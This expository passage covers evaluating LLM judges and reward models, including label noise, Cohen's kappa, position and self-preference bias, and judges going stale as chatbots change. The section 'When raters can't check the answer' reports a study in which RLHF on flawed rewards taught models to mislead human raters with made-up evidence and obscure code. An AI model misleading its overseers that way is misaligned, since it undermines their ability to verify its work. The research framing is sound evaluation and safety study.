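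Most pairs needed little memorization. To see which pairs needed more, the researchers recorded 84 features of each answer, including its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They then tested which differences between the two answers predicted memorization, and found three patterns.

These reward models tended to memorize the obvious pairs, when ideally they would handle those with general rules and save their memory for subtle or controversial ones. When people had strongly preferred one answer, training on the pair made the models much more confident about it but hardly any better at similar pairs they hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest this happens because widening the score gap on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the training loss. For PRISM, they had also built the size of the preference into the loss, which might have encouraged the memorization, but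 the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where they hadn't.

**Models can learn quirks of how the labels were collected.** In PRISM, the models learned which chatbots people tended to prefer, apparently from the chatbots' writing style, and had to memorize the cases where a popular chatbot lost. In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from other users in their English or topics, but nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment.

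The models relied too much on simple cues, favouring longer answers and answers that did what the user asked. These cues often match people's preferences, so they worked on many pairs. The models memorized the exceptions, such as pairs where the user had preferred a refusal or a one-word answer.

Overusing cues matters most on unfamiliar pairs. A reward model can get nearly all its training pairs right by combining "longer is better" with a memorized list of exceptions. Those exceptions don't cover a pair about the company's new product, so the model may score a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one. Measuring its accuracy on the training pairs won't detect this problem.

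The reward models in this study had only one billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiment with three-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions. The researchers also trained them for three passes through the data, even though their accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. A more carefully trained model would probably memorize less. The analysis found associations, so it can't prove that length itself caused a particular score.

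The company can still act on these results cheaply by collecting pairs in which the shorter answer is better, using several chatbots to write the answers, and recording which chatbot wrote each answer and when each rater joined. To test the reward model, it can hold out all the data from some groups of raters and some chatbots, because a random split would leave the same accidental patterns in both the training and the test data.

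### How wrong labels change the measured accuracy

Suppose a judge and the human labels are each right 90% of the time on a pass-or-fail question, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The judge appears to be 82% accurate when it is really 90% accurate. Because 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only 90%, and a company that demands 95% agreement would reject it.

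The distortion can be much worse for one kind of answer than another. The support company's judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. Suppose the people checking 1,000 answers a month mislabel 10% of them at random.

| | True rate | Measured, if 50% of answers are good | Measured, if 90% of answers are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Specificity | 70% | 64% | 40% |

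The 40% arises because bad answers have become rare. Of the 1,000 answers, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The raters correctly label 90 of the bad ones, but they also mislabel 90 of the good ones as bad. Half of the answers labeled bad are therefore good, and the judge rightly passes most of those. Raters need to be more careful as the chatbot improves.

Errors that the judge shares with the raters push the figure the other way. If s is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then

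agreement = 1 − (judge's error rate) − (labels' error rate) + 2s

If the judge and the raters each have a 10% error rate, their agreement is 80% plus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. When their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, which gives the 82% above. If both are wrong on 5%, agreement is 90%, which happens to equal the judge's true accuracy. At 8%, agreement is 96%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, agreement is 100%, even though the judge is still wrong on 10% of cases.

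If the same raters label a reward model's training data and later test it, the model is likely to share their errors. Any judge is also likely to share the raters' errors about the new returns policy if neither the judge nor the raters have seen it. High agreement with the raters is therefore good evidence of a judge's accuracy only when there is some reason to think the judge and the raters make different mistakes.

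### How many people should label each answer

If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. A judge that is 90% accurate would then score 88% against the majority verdicts, instead of 82% against a single rater's labels. Voting lowers accuracy when most raters lack the necessary knowledge. If each rater is right only 40% of the time on questions about a new policy, the majority is right 35% of the time.

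Collecting three labels per answer also means labeling only a third as many answers for the same money. A sensible compromise is to label most answers once and a random portion twice. If two raters agree on 82% of questions that have a clear right answer, and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 10% of the time. The company can use that error rate to work out how well a perfect judge could score against the labels.

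How to handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If someone made a careless mistake, a third reader can settle it. If the raters lacked the facts, an expert should overrule them. If both verdicts are defensible, the company should keep the vote counts, because recording only the majority verdict would make a 3–2 split look the same as a 5–0 vote.

A reward model can learn from the split directly. If three of five people prefer answer A, the training label becomes 0.6 instead of 1, and the loss is

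loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that a person prefers A. This loss is smallest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a majority-vote label of 1, training would keep trying to widen the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such *soft labels* from four public datasets that contain several annotations for each comparison. Five raters give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split, but even a rough estimate is better than treating a close call as unanimous.

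### When raters can't check the answer

Raters sometimes have to judge answers they don't have the time or means to verify. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on rewards that resemble such judgements.

In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer about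 a passage, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

Training made the models' answers more convincing but hardly more correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people approved 41% of the answers before training and 65% after it with the first reward model, and 47% and 70% with the Chatbot Arena one. For programs, approval rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models gave more persuasive made-up evidence and wrote code that was hard to read. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

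When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than training in general.

The time limit makes the passage results less surprising. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which few people can read in three minutes, and the raters were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. The experiment represents hurried crowd workers fairly well but is weak evidence of how experts with time and documents would do. The models were also small ones from 2023, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues (2026) found that their reward models learned superficial cues from ordinary preference data, which supports one step of the explanation. But they didn't train chatbots with those reward models or test whether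 people were fooled.

Persuasive answers can fool both the raters and the judge, and the test then misses the judge's errors. Suppose that, of the company's 500 bad answers, the raters approve the same 150 that the judge wrongly passes, and the raters make no other mistakes. The judge will appear to catch 100% of bad answers instead of 70%, and its measured accuracy will be 95% instead of 80%. More raters working under the same conditions wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone has to check some of the answers slowly, with the documents open.

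### A labelling protocol, and signs that it has failed

The support company could start by having two raters and a returns specialist label the same fifty answers. Where they disagree about standards, the manager responsible for the chatbot should decide and rewrite the question. The final form might ask whether the answer states the policy correctly and, separately, whether its tone is acceptable. Each question needs "arguable" and "can't tell" options so that raters don't have to guess.

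Each month, raters would then label 1,000 random answers in shuffled order with the current policy beside them. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because seeing it could lead them to repeat the judge's mistakes. A second rater would label 200 of the answers independently. The company would also mix in thirty older answers whose labels it has already settled, to check whether the raters' standards are drifting.

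The specialist would recheck fifty answers with no time limit, including some that the raters and the judge both passed, because only those can include bad answers that both missed. The company should keep every individual label, along with who gave it, when, and which version of the chatbot wrote the answer. If it stores only the majority verdict, it can't later find out why people disagreed.

| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
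|---|---|
| Raters give new verdicts on the settled answers | Their standards have drifted, or the policy has changed |
| Raters agree with one another, but the specialist often overrules them | They all lack the same information |
| The judge agrees with the raters much more than with the specialist | The judge and the raters share errors |
| Many "bad" answers turn out to be good on a second look | Bad answers are now so rare that mislabelled good ones swamp them |
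| Nobody ever chooses "arguable" or "can't tell" | Raters are guessing, perhaps because the company pays them for speed |
| The longer answer wins nearly every training comparison | A reward model could do well just by measuring length |
| Raters approve more answers after the chatbot is retrained, but the specialist sees no improvement | The chatbot has become more convincing without becoming more accurate |

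## Measuring agreement, consistency and bias on checked cases

Once the support company has labels it trusts, it can compare them with the judge's verdicts. An answer with both a verdict and a label is a *checked case*. *Raw agreement* is the share of checked cases where the two match.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects raw agreement for the matches that luck would produce:

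κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement you would expect by chance, given the overall pass rates of the judge and the labels. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The company's judge passes 60% of answers, and 50% of answers are good. If the judge passed 60% of answers at random, its verdict would match the correct one 50% of the time (30% where both are "pass" and 20% where both are "fail"), so p_e is 50%. The actual agreement is 80%, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

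Suppose the company also runs a second judge that looks for one violation, the chatbot revealing another customer's details. This happens in 1% of answers. The judge flags 90% of the violations and clears 90% of the clean answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

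Agreement is 90%, compared with 80% for the first judge, but only 90 of the 1,080 flags (about 8%) are correct. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 99% agreement. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.108 + 0.99 × 0.892 = 0.884, so κ is only about 0.14.

That κ is low because the violation is rare. On a test set in which half the answers were violations, the same judge would have a κ of 0.80. A κ measured on a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to live traffic with a different share of violations. *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.80 in both settings. (When half the cases are good, κ and J are equal, which is why both are 0.60 for the company's first judge.) For a rare violation, the most useful figures are the two error rates and the share of flags that would be correct at the violation's real frequency.

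A thousand random answers contain only about ten violations, so each miss lowers the measured detection rate by about ten percentage points. The company should collect known violations separately and use the random sample to measure false alarms.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine companies as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where experts had picked the better answer or declared a tie. They also used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, on subjects including mathematics and coding, labeled to show which answer is objectively correct. From RewardBench, they used 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

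| Benchmark | Range of κ | Average raw agreement | Average gap between agreement and κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376–0.511 | 83% | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.271–0.875 | 79% | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.616–0.898 | 91% | 10 points |

The judges are hard to tell apart on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where random guessing would score 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B agreed about 67% of the time. MT-Bench is therefore little help in choosing a judge of correctness.

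Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise. With 2,391 comparisons, κ on MT-Bench has a margin of error of about 0.03, and probably more because the comparisons share only 80 questions. The judges ranked fifth to seventeenth have κ between 0.430 and 0.465, so their order is close to arbitrary. But Llama's fall to twentieth on JudgeBench is too large to be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked below Llama on MT-Bench, beat it by 17 percentage points on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on every benchmark. Norman and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.6 was too, but their table places it fourth on RewardBench.

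The study used one English prompt for pairwise comparison and turned off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning so that all the judges ran under similar conditions. Judges may give different results with reasoning left on.

### Why 85% agreement became a κ of 0.49

The study's main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has 85% agreement and a κ of 0.49. Correcting for chance wouldn't produce a gap that large if the verdicts were equally common. With two verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70. With three, chance agreement would fall to a third, and κ would be about 0.78.

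Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons the experts called ties when they compute raw agreement, but they appear to include them in κ. In older results from Zheng and colleagues on the same benchmark, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and on 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a κ of 0.49. If the newer judges behave similarly, a bit more than half of the 36-point gap between raw agreement and κ for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from including ties, and the rest comes from correcting for chance.

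The other benchmarks fit this explanation. In a balanced two-way task, κ is 2p_o − 1, so the gap between agreement and κ equals the judge's error rate. The average gaps should therefore be 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench, close to the 24 and 10 in the table. On MT-Bench, the gap should be 17 points, but the table shows 39.

The 85% figure is still suspect because it covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes in Zheng and colleagues' data and leaves out the cases without a clear winner. But a κ of 0.49 doesn't show that GPT-4 is a worse judge than a person. With ties included, two human experts agreed on only 63% of votes, which gives a κ of just under 0.45.

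Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. If a company compares one month's version of its chatbot with the next, agreement will probably be near 70%.

### Changing only what should not matter

Testers can detect some errors without labels. If they change something that doesn't affect quality, such as the order of two answers, and the verdict changes, at least one of the verdicts was wrong or arbitrary.

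Swapping the order of the two answers is the standard test for pairwise judges. Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges this way and found that they reversed an average of 10% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only about 2% on JudgeBench.

A judge may reverse its verdict when two answers are swapped because of *position bias*, which means preferring an answer because of where it appears, or because its verdicts are inconsistent. Repeating the judgment in the same order helps to separate the two causes. On MT-Bench, Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B reversed almost the same share of verdicts, 18% and 19%. But Minimax was among the least consistent judges when the order stayed the same, and it showed little preference for either position, so most of its reversals were probably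 due to inconsistency. Qwen gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when the order stayed the same, and its reversals strongly favored one position.

Norman and colleagues single out Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash for combining a repeatability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. They define position bias as the distance between 50% and the win rate of the answer shown in one position, and report 0.192 for Qwen. If every verdict names a winner, that figure can't be right as defined, because a judge that reverses 19% of its verdicts when the answers change places can move the win rate by at most 9.5 points. Perhaps ties affected the calculation. Qwen still shows that a judge can be both repeatable and biased by position, because on JudgeBench it had a repeatability of 0.979 but reversed 37% of its verdicts when the answers changed places.

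The cautious remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Putting the answers in random order takes half as many calls and is good enough for an average over many cases, but any single verdict may still depend on position. The labels on the answers also matter. Claude-v1, a judge from 2023, chose the first answer in 75% of Zheng and colleagues' near-identical pairs and never consistently favoured the second. When they renamed the assistants, the first answer's advantage disappeared, so the judge had been responding largely to the name "Assistant A".

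**Length.** To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This suggests little length bias, but a near-zero correlation could also hide opposite effects, such as rewarding padding on some questions and penalizing it on others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared, all but Skywork. A company can test its own judge by padding a hundred answers and checking how often the judge prefers the padded versions.

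**Layout and wording.** Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, built software that generates tests of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges marked school essays from PERSUADE, on a scale from 1 to 6, and answers to dangerous requests from the benchmarks FORTRESS and HarmBench. A language model rewrote the answers, a second model checked most of the rewrites, and a person reviewed them. The percentages below show how often a verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

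| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same answer again | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Spacing and indentation | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

The top row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes hurt judges more than paraphrasing does. On the essays, the judges did no better when nothing had changed, so their low scores for altered layout are little evidence of the effect of layout. The fall from 68% to 56% on HarmBench may be real, but each benchmark supplied only ten to sixteen original items. If a judge gets five out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

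The bottom row is more worrying. A judge that passes every answer will look consistent on any test where the verdict should stay the same, so testers also need changes that should reverse the verdict. On FORTRESS, the judges were right on only half of the answers rewritten to reverse the verdict, though some of those rewrites may have been less clear-cut than the reviewers thought.

Dev and colleagues also edited transcripts of AI agents working through harmful tasks, adding violations to 16 transcripts and removing them from another 16. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 added violations, and the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the corrected transcripts, while the others wrongly flagged one each. Claude Opus replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned, a fault worth checking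 for in any judge. Dev and colleagues' software is open source, and a company will learn more by running it on several hundred of its own answers than from these averages.

### Whether judges favour their own model's answers

If a GPT model prefers answers written by GPT, a benchmark that uses it as the judge will be unfair to every other company's chatbot. Measuring this *self-preference* is difficult because the judge's own answers might be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to determine whether this was bias.

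Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They measured how often the judge still voted for its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference, because a judge confused by a hard question will make the same mistake about any model's answer.

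On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, but that was only 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, using other models' wrong answers as a baseline removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference. That percentage exaggerates the correction, because a judge guessing at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and not all of those votes should have been counted as bias in the first place. The remaining preference was concentrated in some of the larger models. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

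Newer models still favour their own answers to medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank an answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the advantage was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

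Roytburg and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this result, because random confusion wouldn't push all eight judges in the same direction. The result might instead come from models using the same standard to write and to judge. A model trained to write cautious, detailed answers may also rate such answers higher, without recognising any of them as its own. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether the judge or the other seven had the better ranking. The bias matters to a company choosing between chatbots, whatever its cause.

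*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that writing style contributes to LLM judges' preference for their own output. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so the judges had no style to recognise. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

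Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each set, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges showed this bias. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing model names slightly weakened self-preference, perhaps because a model doesn't reliably recognise its own name. The safe choice is to hide authorship and use a judge from a different company than the chatbots under test. A judge from the same family may not be neutral either, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies that preference separately from self-preference by never letting judges score their own answers.

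### How many times to run the judge

Norman and colleagues recommend running a judge at least three times on each test case, with the randomness setting (temperature) at zero and stored responses turned off so that the judge produces a new verdict each time. Three runs over a few hundred cases are enough to measure how repeatable a judge's verdicts are.

The number of runs needed to settle a single verdict depends on how consistent the judge is on that question. In Yagubyan's trials, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. If every question had that rate and the runs were independent, a majority of three runs would be wrong about the judge's usual verdict 5% of the time, and a majority of five 2% of the time. In practice, the judge is more consistent than this on most questions and close to evenly split on a few. If it favours A in 55% of runs, identifying A as its usual choice with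 95% confidence would take about 270 runs, so it is more sensible to call the verdict a tie.

When running a pairwise judge a second time, it is better to swap the order of the answers than to repeat the same prompt. On MT-Bench, individual runs differed from a judge's majority verdict about 3% of the time, while swapping the order reversed 10% of verdicts. For verdicts that matter, a reasonable rule is to run the judge three times in each order and send the case to a person if fewer than five of the six runs agree. A monthly average over 100,000 answers needs only one run per answer, because random variation largely cancels out. More runs don't remove bias from either individual verdicts or averages.

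### What reward-model benchmarks predict

A reward model scores answers, so the natural test is whether it gives the best answer the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is unlikely to have been trained on them. In five of the areas, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%.

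The questions with several right answers test how a reward model scores equally correct answers, which ordinary comparisons don't test. For example, "red" and "green" are both right if someone asks for a colour of the rainbow. The model should score both above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green".

When RewardBench 2 came out in 2025, the best evaluator scored 77%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Evaluators had the most trouble judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, and most of the top evaluators scored near 40% on this task. Malik and colleagues labeled a factual answer accurate when two language models agreed that it was, so a reward model that shares those models' mistakes will score higher than it should.

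*RewardBench 2* tested whether its scores predict how well reward models choose answers in practice. Each of 113 reward models picked the best of sixteen answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. The models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so this result is less informative for choosing between two good models.

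The scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. Very weak reward models produced poor chatbots, but those scoring from 50% to 68% produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the chatbot. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but has to compare the rest in its own training setup.

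Preference Proxy Evaluations, published by Frick and colleagues in 2024, has two parts. One tests whether a reward model picks correct answers to questions from existing benchmarks, and the other whether it agrees with people's preferences on questions that people wrote. A reward model can do well on one and badly on the other, just as Llama 3.3 70B did on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Frick and colleagues also compared scores with the results of RLHF training. Malik and colleagues point out that this kind of correlation depends on which later tasks researchers choose, so it is hard to tell which benchmark better predicts training results.

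### A minimum test set

The support company can test its judge with the 1,000 answers its staff already label each month and a few hundred extra cases.

| Test | Cases | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 1,000 random ones | Sensitivity, specificity and κ |
| Serious violations | 100 known ones | Share caught, and share of flags that would be right at the real frequency |
| No change | 100 answers, three runs each | Share of verdicts that vary |
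| Irrelevant change | The same 100, reformatted, paraphrased and padded | Extra variation compared with no change |
| Relevant change | 100 good answers, each with one fact made wrong | Share that the judge now fails |
| Order, for pairwise judges | 100 pairs, both ways round | Share reversed, and which position gains |
| Authorship | 100 questions answered by the judge's own model and two others | Judge's ranking compared with people's |

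If none of 100 verdicts changes, the true rate of change is probably below 3%. That is low enough for a monthly quality figure but may be too high for a judge that decides which complaints a person reads. The company should run the whole set again whenever the judge's provider updates the model, which providers sometimes do without announcing it.

A judge can pass all of these tests and still share the labellers' mistakes or be much worse at judging answers about the new product. The random sample contains only about five of those answers, so misjudging all of them would lower the judge's measured accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

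## Testing the evaluator on new questions, new models and new domains

The company's monthly check uses a random sample of answers. Developers of reward models similarly set aside a random tenth of their labelled pairs for testing and train on the rest. But a random test only measures how well an evaluator does on more cases of the same kind, and the evaluator can do well on those for reasons that no longer apply when the cases change.

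### How a random test set hides a bad shortcut

Imagine the company's judge ignores what an answer says and passes anything longer than 80 words. On familiar products this works fairly well, because the chatbot's good answers usually list several steps and its bad ones are often short and vague. The chatbot has less information about the new product, and half of its bad answers about that product are long and evasive.

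| | Good answers over 80 words | Bad answers over 80 words | Accuracy of the length rule, if half are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar products | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| New product | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| All products, after a switch to a wordier chatbot | 100% | 100% | 50% |

On familiar products, the length rule has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the same rates the company measured for its real judge. So the company can't tell from these figures whether the real judge assesses the content or just the length. Checking ten thousand more random answers would make both figures more precise, but the company still couldn't tell which it was.

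A random test can lead the company to choose the worse judge. Suppose a second judge compares each answer with the company's policy and is right 78% of the time on every product. The length rule scores two points higher on the random test, but eight points lower on the new product and 28 points lower after the switch to the wordier chatbot. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learn shortcuts like the length rule.

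### When old accuracy carries over

An evaluator's accuracy on new cases is an average over the kinds of case among them:

accuracy on new cases = sum over kinds of (share of new cases of that kind × accuracy on that kind)

The company can fill in this formula from old checked cases if the evaluator is still right as often on each kind of case as it was before, and if the old cases include enough of each kind to measure its accuracy. The mix of kinds can change.

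For example, suppose the judge is right on 85% of answers about deliveries and 75% of answers about returns, and the old sample contains equal numbers of each, for an accuracy of 80%. In December, 80% of the questions are about deliveries. The company can predict an accuracy of 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 83% without checking any new answers. Statisticians call this *reweighting*. Each old case gets a weight equal to its category's share of the new questions divided by that category's share of the old sample, or 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for deliveries and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for returns.

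If the old sample has no cases of some kind, that division is by zero and there is nothing to reweight. A handful of cases is little better. Suppose the new product grows from 0.5% of the chatbot's answers to 30%. Each of the five checked answers about it now counts 60 times, and each of the other 995 about 0.7 times, so a single verdict among those five moves the estimated accuracy by six percentage points. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

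effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here it is about 54, so the company's 1,000 checks are worth only 54.

The company could avoid the huge weights by describing cases more broadly, as "returns" instead of "returns of the new product", because it has plenty of old returns questions. But the estimate would then be right only if the judge does as well on returns of the new product as on other returns, which is what the company wanted to find out. The first condition can also fail when new cases look the same as old ones. This happened after the company cut its return period, and no weighting of old verdicts could have corrected for it.

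*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for reward models, lists two ways to handle unfamiliar cases. The developer can try to detect them and pass them to a person, or widen the training data until it covers them. Both cost more than reweighting because they require new human judgements.

### New questions and new answers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls a change in the questions "prompt shift" and a change in the answers "response shift". Prompt shift happens when someone trains a reward model on one subject and uses it on another. Response shift happens when a different model answers the same questions, or when the chatbot has changed.

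LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, on a small reward model that picks the better of two English summaries of a text. They used software to translate the text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
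|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the text did. The translation software may have caused some of that loss by making good and bad summaries harder to tell apart.

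The small loss from translating the text may partly reflect how little the reward model uses that text. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words at random, accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the text had become completely random. A reward model that can still pick the "better" summary of gibberish is probably judging the summaries mostly by themselves. An evaluator that hardly uses the question loses little accuracy when the question changes, but it also can't detect an answer to the wrong question.

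The experiment also shows why an evaluator's confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong. When the researchers scrambled a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Confidence fell far enough to match accuracy only when they scrambled most of the words. An answer about a new product written in the chatbot's usual style is much more like the summaries with a few scrambled words.

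### How long a trained judge stays accurate

Companies often train a small model as a judge because it is cheaper to run than a large one. They train it on answers from models available at the time, but it then has to grade answers from newer ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects the judge's grading.

The researchers began with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models each attempted every problem 20 times. The weaker group, mostly older models, was right 17–26% of the time, and the stronger group was right 42–50% of the time. The researchers then paired one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, both from the same model, so that a judge couldn't pick the right one by recognising the better model's style. The pairs from the weaker and stronger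 groups covered the same problems.

The researchers trained judges from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, with 8 billion parameters each, and Mistral-Small-24B, with 24 billion. They used three training recipes. The first had the judge imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o, the second used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones, and the third combined the two. A judge got credit for a pair of solutions only if it picked the right one in both presentation orders.

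Two of the measures are easiest to see in a grid. These figures are invented:

| | Tested on weaker models' answers | Tested on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 60% | 55% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 60% | 62% |

*FutureProof* is the change in the old judge's accuracy when it switches to judging the stronger models' answers, here 55 − 60 = −5 points. *RefreshAdvantage* is the gain in accuracy on the stronger models' answers from retraining the judge on them, here 62 − 55 = 7 points.

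FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of base model and training recipe, and RefreshAdvantage was positive for all nine. With DPO, retraining improved the 24-billion-parameter judge by 7.6 points and Ministral-8B by 4.3. With imitation alone, the gains were small, and with 2,500 pairs in each test set, a difference of a point or two could be noise.

Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker ones', so the stronger models' answers weren't harder for a judge trained on similar ones. This mostly answers the objection that any judge would do worse on stronger models because their mistakes are subtler. The retrained judges also did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers. Together, these results imply that an old judge's loss on the stronger models' answers can't have been much larger than its gain from retraining.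 For the larger DPO judge, the loss was at most about 7.6 points, which is modest but could change which of two similar chatbots wins a comparison.

Extra training may be enough to update an old judge without retraining it from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained the three old DPO judges for one extra pass on the stronger models' answers, two of them did almost as well on those answers as judges trained only on them.

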